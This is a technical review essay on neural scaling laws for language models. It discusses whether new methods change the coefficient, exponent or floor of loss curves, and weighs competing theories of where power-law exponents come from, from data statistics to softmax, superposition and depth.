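The opposite mistake is to adopt a method with a better coefficient but a worse exponent, which looks good in small runs but loses its advantage as scale grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Data filtering may be an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a finding that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute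 it is best not to filter.

To tell a coefficient gain from an exponent gain, researchers need to train both methods at several sizes and see whether the compute-equivalent gain changes. Chen and colleagues did this for a transformer that gets deeper partway through training. Its gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at $10^{18}$ FLOP to 1.55 at $10^{20}$. Extended downward, that trend reaches 1 at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, so the new design was ahead throughout the tested range. On a second text dataset, the fitted curves gave a gain of 1.8 at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and 2.7 at $10^{25}$. The last number is an extrapolation almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so I would not treat it as a measured saving.

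Such trends are also very sensitive to tuning. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller change that normalizes the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier layer's output. When they reused the standard transformer's training settings, the loss of one small model rose by just 0.0078 nats, and the exponent gain disappeared across the range of sizes. Poor tuning can also create a false exponent gain if the old method's settings get worse as the models grow.

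### Measured progress depends on the reference

Suppose a laboratory adopts the method with an exponent of 0.18 and then discovers nothing else. Its training compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues give for notable models. Measured against the old method, its effective compute grows by $4.1^{1.2}$, or 5.4 times a year. The compute-equivalent gain therefore rises by about 33 percent a year, which looks like steady progress in methods, but it would not rise at all if the new method were the baseline.

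*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats an exponent gain as a multiplier, here 1.2, on the logarithmic growth rate of investment in compute. A coefficient gain raises effective compute once and does not change its later growth rate.

Gundlach and colleagues show how large the difference can get using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. If the reference is an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year as compute increases. If the reference is an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2 because they assume that mixture-of-experts provides a constant gain. Forethought cites later estimates of 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 times at $10^{20}$, both from studies in which the gain increased with compute.

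According to Forethought's account of the same research, methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured along the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. The corresponding doubling times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively.

Most estimates of progress don't distinguish a better coefficient from a better exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. In its preferred model, better methods multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens by a factor that depends only on the date. The paper also tested models whose exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 against about 0.91 for the preferred model,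 so this test is weak evidence that exponents stayed fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly assumes that better methods raise the line of capability scores against log compute without changing its slope.

It is hard to tell from history whether progress came from a better coefficient or a better exponent, because training compute grew while methods improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better methods stop helping if compute stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that with fixed compute they might find methods suited to small runs.

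### Lower floors and better splits

Some gains grow with scale without any change in the exponent. Suppose a new method lowers the floor by $\delta$ nats and leaves both $a$ and $\gamma$ alone. To match it, the old method must remove an extra $\delta$ from its own reducible loss $R$, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of

$$\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{R}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

As compute grows, the reducible loss $R$ shrinks, so the same reduction $\delta$ in the floor becomes a larger share of it. On Chinchilla's published curve, lowering the floor by 0.05 nats has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.7 at $10^{21}$ FLOP, by 13 at $10^{25}$ and by nearly 1,000 at $10^{27}$. Beyond about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, no amount of compute would bring the old method down to the new method's loss, which is below the old floor.

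A longer context or different training data can lower the floor. A model trained on one mixture of text and tested on another has some extra loss from the mismatch however long it trains, and a better mixture reduces that loss. Floors should be compared on the same test text. Gundlach and colleagues list published floors between 1.68 and 2.01 nats for various text collections, and a lower one may only mean that the text is easier to predict.

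In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks to avoid comparing losses across datasets. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, they found that improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and improvements in model design to using 3.7 times as much. A gain measured at one scale can't show whether better data changed the coefficient, the exponent or the floor. They suspect that filtering matters more for small models, and that some gains from model design appear only at larger scales.

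A lower floor can also look like a higher exponent. Chen and colleagues estimated the floor from the standard transformer and used it for every other design. If one of those designs had a lower floor, subtracting the transformer's floor would make its line too steep.

Correcting the split between parameters and data also gives a gain that grows with compute. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the allocation rule that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Kaplan's work gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's formula gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues derived an expression for the compute saved by the correction, assuming that Chinchilla's formula is right. It gives almost no gain near $10^{19}$ FLOP, 1.8 times at $10^{21}$, 7 times at $10^{23}$ and 46 times at $10^{25}$. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the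 largest models of their time.

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same under both rules. But Kaplan's rule increases data only as $C^{0.27}$, so the data penalty eventually dominates and falls as $C^{-0.27 \times 0.28}$, or $C^{-0.076}$. The best split gives $C^{-0.154}$. Switching to the best split therefore achieves a slope that the training method already allowed, and a laboratory that already uses it gains nothing more from this correction. How much the correction contributed to past progress is uncertain, because it is often unclear which rule developers followed.

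## Why do power laws appear, and what sets the exponent?

A laboratory that already splits its compute well can get a steeper curve only by changing the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and whether it can change them depends on where they come from. Most theories trace them to the data, either because text varies in many independent ways at once or because it holds a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. Lavie and colleagues call this a leading hypothesis. Newer theories trace the power law to the network and how it trains, so it would appear even if the data contained no power law.

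### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. Photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways than that, so they lie on a thin curved sheet within the space, called a manifold. The number of independent directions along the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, $d$. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a trained network is in effect fitting a function on such a manifold.

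Their exponent follows from a short argument. A network with $N$ parameters can cut the sheet into roughly $N$ patches, each about $N^{-1/d}$ across, and fit a flat piece to the function in each patch. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the patch's width. The loss grows as the square of the miss, so

$$L - E \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}.$$

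This is slow in high dimensions because halving the patch width takes twice as many patches in one dimension but 4,096 times as many in twelve.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on networks trained to imitate other, randomly chosen networks, where they could vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent. The formula is harder to test on language. Chinchilla's $\alpha$ of 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12 and Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53, but much of that difference comes from how the two fits treat the floor. A fitted exponent therefore can't be used to measure the dimension. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

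*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. Examples lie closer together on the sheet as their number grows, and the data exponent is again inversely proportional to $d$. This holds when the resource being scaled is the bottleneck. When a model has far more of a resource than it needs, the leftover error is noise that averages out, and the exponent is 1 whatever the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls that exponent "trivial" for this reason. Both cases seem to occur in a family of chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), where the exponent is about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data. The data exponent implies a dimension of at least 7.4.

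If this theory is right, different data, or a different way of presenting the same data to the network, might steepen the slope by lowering $d$. Relabelling the data probably would not steepen it. When Bahri and colleagues merged a dataset's classes into broader ones, the data exponent stayed the same, which suggests that the networks were mostly learning the shape of the inputs. Bahri and colleagues also propose that automated searches for better architectures could optimize the exponent directly.

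### Common facts first, rare facts later

Another way to put the power law in the data is to look at how often things occur. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied about the simplest learner possible. Each example contains one fact, and the learner remembers every fact it has seen and knows nothing about the rest. If fact $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all examples, the chance that a test question concerns an unseen fact after $D$ examples is

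$$\sum_{k} p_k\,(1-p_k)^D.$$

Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the $k$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $k^{-z}$. With $z = 1.5$, the most common fact makes up 38 percent of examples and the hundredth makes up 0.04 percent. The table compares this distribution with one in which 1,000 facts are equally common.

| Examples seen | Questions about unseen facts, Zipf's law | Questions about unseen facts, equal frequencies |
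|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94% | effectively 0 |

When the frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law, the error falls as a power law in the amount of data, because the learner picks up the common facts almost at once and most later examples only repeat what it knows. Hutter's formula for the exponent is $(z-1)/z$, where the $k$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $k^{-z}$. For $z = 3/2$ the exponent is 1/3, so a thousand times the data divides the error by ten. If all facts are equally frequent, the error falls exponentially. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning in general, with exponential curves in uniform environments and power laws in environments with a long tail of rare situations.

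Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, also applied the idea to network size. They suppose that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently used ones first. A network with room for $n$ quanta still incurs loss on all the rarer ones, whose total frequency falls as $n^{-(z-1)}$. In the example above, a network that holds the 100 most common facts misses 7.6 percent of the questions, and one that holds 10,000 misses 0.77 percent. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, the parameter exponent is $z-1$, here 1/2. The model also explains how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, since the loss averages over many small jumps.

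Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law of about the right steepness. The match is weaker than it looks, because they compared this steepness with a scaling exponent fitted without a floor, and including the floor nearly doubles the exponent for these models. Still, the frequency argument applies outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found Zipf's law in the board positions that the game-playing program AlphaZero reaches in Connect Four and Pentago.

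The quantization model also predicts how the two exponents are related. Both depend only on $z$, so a parameter exponent of 0.34 requires a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. Chinchilla's published data exponent of 0.28 is fairly close to that, but the refitted value of 0.37 is about five standard errors away. The quanta also can't simply be words, because word frequencies have $z$ close to 1, and at $z = 1$ the model predicts a parameter exponent of zero.

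The exponent can change even if the skill frequencies stay the same. In the quantization model, a network learns all its skills in parallel, and the time it needs for each is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which the network learns skills one after another and each takes about equally long. In the Domino model, the exponent for training steps is $z-1$ instead of $(z-1)/z$, or 1/2 instead of 1/3 in the example. The exponents for training steps and parameters are then equal, which agrees better with the refit.

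All of this assumes that facts are independent, so that knowing one never helps with another. But language is full of rules that each cover many cases. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped learning curve in a model where nested rules generate the data. The number of examples needed to reach the steep part of the curve grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting.

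### A bias in the optimiser

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines pattern frequencies with the learner's behaviour. It defines a frontier, $k_\star$, as the rank that separates the patterns a network has learned from the rarer ones it hasn't. The reducible loss is the total frequency of the patterns beyond the frontier, which is proportional to $k_\star^{-(z-1)}$. The scaling law for a resource then follows from how fast the frontier moves outward as that resource increases.

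| Resource | Growth of the frontier | Exponent of the reducible loss | Exponent at $z = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters $N$ | $N^{h}$ | $h(z-1)$ | 1/2 if $h = 1$ |
| Examples $D$ | $D^{1/z}$ | $(z-1)/z$ | 1/3 |
| Training steps $\tau$ | $\tau^{1/(zb)}$ | $(z-1)/(zb)$ | 1/6 if $b = 2$ |

Here $h$ describes how efficiently an architecture turns parameters into stored patterns, and $b$ describes the optimiser's bias toward common patterns. Each time a pattern appears in training, gradient descent removes some fraction of the remaining error on it. Zou and colleagues take that fraction to be proportional to $p_k^{\,b-1}$. At $b = 1$, each appearance removes the same fraction of the error whether the pattern is rare or common. For deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, they derive that $b$ is at least 2. The network then learns rare patterns more slowly both because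 they seldom appear and because it learns less from each appearance. In the example with $z = 1.5$, halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as many steps at $b = 1$ and 64 times as many at $b = 2$.

Reducing the number of times a network must see a pattern before learning it changes the coefficient but not the data exponent. To change the exponents, Zou and colleagues suggest pruning the data so that frequencies fall off faster, which raises $z$, or ordering the examples in a curriculum, which might change $b$. They tested neither method. Pruning rare patterns from the training text also doesn't remove them from the text that the model will later have to predict.

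Their experiments used an artificial task with 1,000 tokens. The data exponents matched the formula for several values of $z$, and $b$ came out at 2.03. This confirms the mathematics for a task built to satisfy its assumptions, but leaves open whether language satisfies them too. They also attribute the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla to a difference in which resource was the bottleneck. The experiments with embedding parameters explain the disagreement more directly.

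### Random walks with no power law in them

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They built a network of 8,192 nodes by joining randomly chosen pairs with about 53,000 links. They then generated random walks on it, in which each step goes to one of the current node's neighbours (13 on average) with equal probability, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node from the walk so far. The number of neighbours clusters tightly around its average and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so a power law in the loss could not come from one in the data.

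The loss followed power laws anyway, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. The best exponential curves had squared errors 24 times as large for data and 7 times as large for parameters. The results were much the same with a graph whose links do follow a power law. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data, although power laws in language could still influence the exponent for language models.

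There is an obvious way to solve this task without a neural network, which is to count how often each node follows each other node. An estimate of a probability from $D$ observations has a variance proportional to $1/D$. The excess loss is proportional to the variance, so with enough data the counting method has an exponent of 1. The transformers managed only 0.75. On this task, then, the data alone don't set the exponent, because a different method gets a better one from the same walks. (Counting has an unfair advantage, since whoever chooses it already knows that only the current node matters.)

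The researchers then trained two-layer transformers on data that resembled language more and more closely. They sampled the simplest text from a table of how often each token follows another, and used small transformers to generate the intermediate kinds.

| Training data | Approximate entropy | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a table of token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
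| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent fell by half, nearly all of it in the first step up from token pairs. The data exponent changed much less. So the data do influence the exponents, and so does the method. In another set of runs on natural text, with a different rule for adjusting the training settings to a network's width, the parameter exponent was 0.35. (The context length and batch size differed too.)

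Barkeshli and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, but they suggest that a power law might develop in the network's internal activations, or that larger networks have more easily reachable low-loss solutions, which gradient descent finds in fewer steps. They also warn that their results on random graphs depended more on careful tuning than their results on language did.

### Three mechanisms with fixed exponents

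Liu and Gore do offer mechanisms. In their position paper they argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed, and that the details of data and design change only the coefficients. Their formula is

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + E.$$

Here $m$ is the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, and $\ell$ is the number of layers. Training time, $\tau$, is the sum of the step sizes over the run.

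The power of one third comes from softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores for all the tokens into probabilities. It makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{y}$, where $y$ is the token's score. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to spread its scores far apart. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that when $s$ is large, but still far below what the true probabilities require, the loss is proportional to $1/s$. Roughly, the model is still unsure only where its two highest scores lie within about one unit of each other, and the share of such cases shrinks as $1/s$. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so it shrinks as $1/s^2$. Training changes $s$ at a rate proportional to the gradient, which gives

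$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto \tau^{1/3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{loss} \propto \tau^{-1/3}.$$

This derivation does not depend on how often different patterns occur. In small experiments, Liu and colleagues found the same exponent when they gave the data a power-law structure, added layers, or switched to recognising handwritten digits. When the correct probabilities were nearly equal across tokens, the loss fell almost exponentially. The power law should also end once $s$ gets close to its target.

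It is less clear whether language falls within the right range. Liu and colleagues use Chinchilla's floor to estimate that the target spread is at least 6.87, and that the peaked regime starts at about 4.55. That leaves little room for a spread that is large but still far below the target, although many contexts are much more predictable than the average. The direct evidence from Pythia models is better. The training part of their loss fell with exponents close to one third, and the curves for different model sizes coincided. But the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights, and acknowledge that their solvable model doesn't explain why this also gives one third.

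The width term comes from superposition. A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so it can't give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network that compresses many features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them. When the network keeps only the $m$ most common features, the exponent is $z-1$, as in the quantization model. When it keeps all the features, their directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. The squared overlap between directions is about $1/m$ at best, and the error shrinks in proportion to the squared overlap.

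Even then, the width exponent depends on the feature frequencies if they are skewed enough. In these experiments the exponent was about 1 or $2(z-1)$, whichever was larger, so the threshold was $z = 1.5$. Liu and colleagues argue that language falls below this threshold because tokens have $z$ near 1, but nobody knows the frequencies of the more abstract features inside a model. Across four families of open models, they fitted a width exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. A stronger test would check whether measured interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in the width or the feature statistics.

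For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) examines how each layer changes a token's representation. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 99.6 percent of tokens received small, similar-sized updates throughout the middle layers. If layers built complex ideas out of simpler ones, easy tokens would instead be finished after a few layers. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which counts against the idea that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps. The remaining possibility is that many layers do much the same job with independent errors. Averaging over $\ell$ such layers would leave a squared error proportional to $1/\ell$.

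The fitted depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. Small networks had an exponent near 1 early in training and an exponent of 3 once they had learned to follow a smooth path well. The fit therefore seems to rule out a network that follows a smooth path well, but an undertrained network that follows a smooth path could be mistaken for one that averages.

The exponents for parameters and compute follow from these three. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameter count by 8. It also halves both penalties, so the parameter exponent is 1/3. When the model reads its text only once, the number of tokens is roughly proportional to training time, so the data exponent is also 1/3 and the compute exponent is 1/6.

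### The fits behind the hypothesis

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models, first with the exponents fixed and then, as a check, with the exponents free.

| Models | Exponent | Predicted | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
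| Farseer | parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All of these exponents are close to the predictions, but some differ by more than the stated errors. The width exponent is about two standard errors too low, and the parameter exponent for Farseer, an independently trained family, is about three standard errors too low. The Farseer runs can't be used to test width and depth separately because the designers always increased them in proportion. Liu and Gore also left out 80 of the 404 Farseer runs because the models had trained too little for the formula to apply. Excluding them is reasonable for a theory about well-trained models, but it makes the test easier to pass.

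The Chinchilla exponents are too uncertain for their match to be strong evidence. Liu and Gore call the universality of the exponents a hypothesis that needs more work, and say they are exploring its consequences "before its full verification".

If the hypothesis is right, some changes to the architecture would still improve the exponents, and Liu estimates the effect of two. If layers built on each other's results instead of averaging, a fixed depth might be enough, and the reducible loss would fall as $C^{-1/5}$, so halving it would take 32 times the compute. If the model first chose a cluster of plausible tokens and then a token within it, its target probabilities would be less peaked. In the best case, training time would stop being a bottleneck and the reducible loss would fall as $C^{-1/3}$, so halving it would take 8 times the compute, though Liu is less confident about this. Liu's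 most optimistic exponent, 1/2, requires both changes. Liu has no proposal for improving the width term.

### Does training run out of steps or out of text?

Liu and Gore argue that the power law in data is a by-product of the one in training time, because longer runs usually use more text. They conclude that the number of training steps, rather than the amount of unique text, limits pretraining. Once the text is good and varied enough, further steps on the same text could keep lowering the loss. A shortage of new text would then matter less, but the extra steps would still require compute.

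This is the most speculative part of the argument. The derivation assumes that each step follows the gradient of the true loss, and the small experiments behind it could draw new inputs without limit. A model trained repeatedly on a finite text follows the gradient of the loss on that text, including its accidental patterns. Repeated training also can't reveal an independent fact that the text doesn't contain, as Hutter's learner shows. Liu and Gore require data of sufficient quality and diversity, but they give no formula for how much is enough.

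### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The simplest forms of the two views predict different results for several experiments.

| Experiment | If the data set the exponents | If Liu and Gore are right |
|---|---|---|
| Change the frequencies of patterns, keep the network | The exponents change | Only the coefficients change, unless frequencies are very skewed |
| Keep the text, replace softmax over the whole vocabulary | The exponents stay the same | The exponent for training time changes |
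| Take more steps on the same varied text | The loss levels off when only unseen patterns remain | The loss keeps falling as $\tau^{-1/3}$ |
| Follow individual patterns during training | The network learns them in order of frequency | The network improves on many at once |

The theory of Zou and colleagues falls between the columns, since a different output layer might change the optimiser's bias, $b$.

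Barkeshli and colleagues have already done a version of the first experiment, and the results fit neither view well. The exponents changed with the data, which is evidence against fixed exponents. But power laws also appeared when the data contained none, and the data exponent on random walks was more than twice the predicted one third. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory doesn't apply to tiny networks trained on artificial walks. That reply would be more convincing if they had specified in advance which tasks the theory covers.

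Both views could also be right at different stages of training. Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. This matches the exponent early in training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. Later the exponent rises to about one third. If data statistics determine the early exponent and softmax determines the later one, changing the text should change the exponent early in a run but not later.

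### What "universal" means here

Liu and Gore take the word "universality" from statistical physics. Near certain phase transitions, very different materials share the same exponents because the exponents depend on only a few broad properties. Materials that share those properties form a universality class, and other classes have other exponents. Liu and Gore's class consists of systems that use softmax to learn peaked probabilities by following a gradient, represent more features than they have dimensions, and use their layers mainly for averaging. They expect several transformer variants to stay in the class with different coefficients, and they cite preliminary evidence that other classes exist.

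If the hypothesis were fully confirmed, it would therefore show that today's language models share a slope that better data and tuning can't easily change, but other learners could still have different slopes. For example, the method that learns a random walk by counting uses neither softmax nor gradients, and its exponent is 1.

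## Has any change of method improved an exponent?

If Liu and Gore are right, better data and tuning should not have changed the exponent for language models, but a sufficiently different architecture might have. Nearly every change to a language model's architecture, optimiser or dataset that researchers have tested at several scales has lowered the coefficient rather than improved the exponent. The clearest exception is the move from LSTMs to transformers. In other fields, a few changes have raised exponents a great deal.

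### Early evidence for fixed slopes

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues measured how error fell with more data in four fields. The exponents were about 0.07 for word-level language models, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for image and speech recognition. At these rates, halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data for language modelling and ten times as much for speech. Different architectures within a field had nearly the same exponent, and the researchers concluded that better models shift the error curve without making it steeper.

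In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the data exponent for translation changed little when they replaced part of a transformer with an LSTM, used a decoder-only transformer, filtered the training text or added artificial noise to it. A constant multiple of data could therefore make up for a slightly worse architecture or noisier text. Training on machine-translated text, however, made the exponent worse.

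Results like these made it natural to assume that each better method multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor. On that assumption, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where those gains came from by undoing improvements in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped components one at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

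| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original sinusoidal one | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Simpler normalization (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 times |
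| Different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 times |

The complete modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach that loss, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains would have given a factor of 21.7. An old component may do worse inside a modern transformer than it did in its original design, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it is. Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenizers included, the total gain at this scale is only about 76-fold.

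The missing gains could come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can directly access any earlier token within its context. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text, along with a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 nats from each loss and fitted a power law in compute to the results.

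| Architecture | Compute exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 nats to 29 times at 4.4. On the fitted curves, this advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The modern transformer's advantage over the retro one grows by a factor of only 1.1, small enough that imperfect tuning could explain it. The curves for SGD and AdamW were also nearly parallel, though SGD was much less stable.

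Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a factor of 352 if developers split their compute by Kaplan's rule. Correcting the split gives another factor of 3.7, and all the gains that don't depend on scale give a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360. This figure, from the latest version of the work, replaces the 6,930 in their conference abstract.

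Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 is smaller than Ho's 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain the gap, as could many small improvements that nobody tested. The gap may also not be real. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that Ho's method may overstate progress by about a factor of ten, because compute and measured efficiency rose together. Plausible changes to the exponents would raise or lower the total of 3,360 by a factor of seven or more, so its rough agreement with 22,000 is weak support for the breakdown.

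### How solid is the LSTM's shallower slope?

All of these runs were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOP. The extrapolation to 2023 extends five orders of magnitude beyond that. Even the 29-fold gap seems to rest on a short extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches 4.4 nats only at several times $10^{17}$ FLOP, more than the largest run used.

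The shared floor is another weak point. When Gundlach and colleagues let the fits choose a floor for each architecture, the results were all close to 1.9 nats. But on the fitted curves, the largest transformer run is still about 2 nats above that floor and the largest LSTM run nearly 3, so the data can't say much about where it lies. An LSTM might well have a higher floor, because of its fixed-size memory. If its floor were 2.2 nats, its exponent would come out at about 0.075, and the gap between the two exponents would shrink by almost a third. (The transformer would still win at large scale, but partly because of its lower floor.)

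Tuning could matter just as much. Older LSTM recipes recommend dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Leaving it out cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might change the slopes. But they cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who also found, in models of speech sounds, that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

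The difference between the two architectures is more informative than either exponent. Porian and colleagues got between 0.092 and 0.106 for transformers with the same tokenizer and similar text, close to the 0.093 here, while Chinchilla's exponent is 0.154. These transformer exponents differ by more than the transformer's and the LSTM's do in this experiment. A higher exponent from another study, with different text and a different tokenizer, is therefore not evidence of a better method. Liu and Gore predict 0.167, so these runs may also be too small to reach the regime their theory describes.

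Mixture-of-experts could be a second exception, if the later estimates that Forethought cites are right.

### Can a better optimiser steepen the curve?

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent learns more slowly in directions where the data vary less. Newer optimisers such as Muon rescale each update so that the model learns at a similar speed in many directions. If gradient descent's slow learning of rare patterns helps to set the exponent, as Zou and colleagues propose, these optimisers might improve it.

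Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether the optimizer changes the exponent in a simple model, where a fixed layer of random neurons feeds a single trainable layer. They used artificial data whose variance falls off about as steeply as they expect for language. The exponent for the number of neurons was 0.12 with gradient descent, 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon. On data whose variance falls off much more slowly, it was 0.30 with gradient descent and 0.35 with the stand-in for Muon.

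Part of the gap probably comes from stopping gradient descent after only 2,000 steps. With enough steps, it would train a single linear layer about as well as the other methods do. The other methods help when the number of steps is limited, but this doesn't show that the optimiser changes what a network of a given size can eventually learn.

Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, derived a better exponent by changing momentum. With momentum, each update follows a running average of recent gradients as well as the current one. Ordinary momentum averages over a fixed number of steps, and in their model it has the same exponents as SGD. They lengthened the averaging period in proportion to the time already spent training. This alone lets noise build up until training becomes unstable, so they also reduced the weight of the averaged gradient over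 time.

Suppose the $j$-th component of the data has a typical size of $j^{-a}$. With the best rate of shrinking, $t$ steps of the new method do about as much as

$$t^{\,2-\frac{1}{2a}}$$

steps of SGD, apart from a constant factor. For $a = 1$ the power is 1.5, so 10,000 steps do the work of about a million, and any loss that falls as a power of training time gets an exponent 1.5 times as large. The improvement holds whenever $a$ is greater than one half. LSTMs trained on text also had a better exponent with this method than with SGD.

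But language-model developers don't use SGD. Much the same group applied the idea to AdamW and to transformers of up to 2.6 billion parameters in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. Their optimiser, ADANA, was up to 40 percent more compute-efficient than AdamW, and the advantage held up or grew with scale. With a different value for the setting that controls how much weight the averaged gradient gets, the advantage shrank in the larger models, as Muon's did. A higher exponent would make the advantage grow, but a gain this small could also come from slightly worse tuning of AdamW at the largest sizes.

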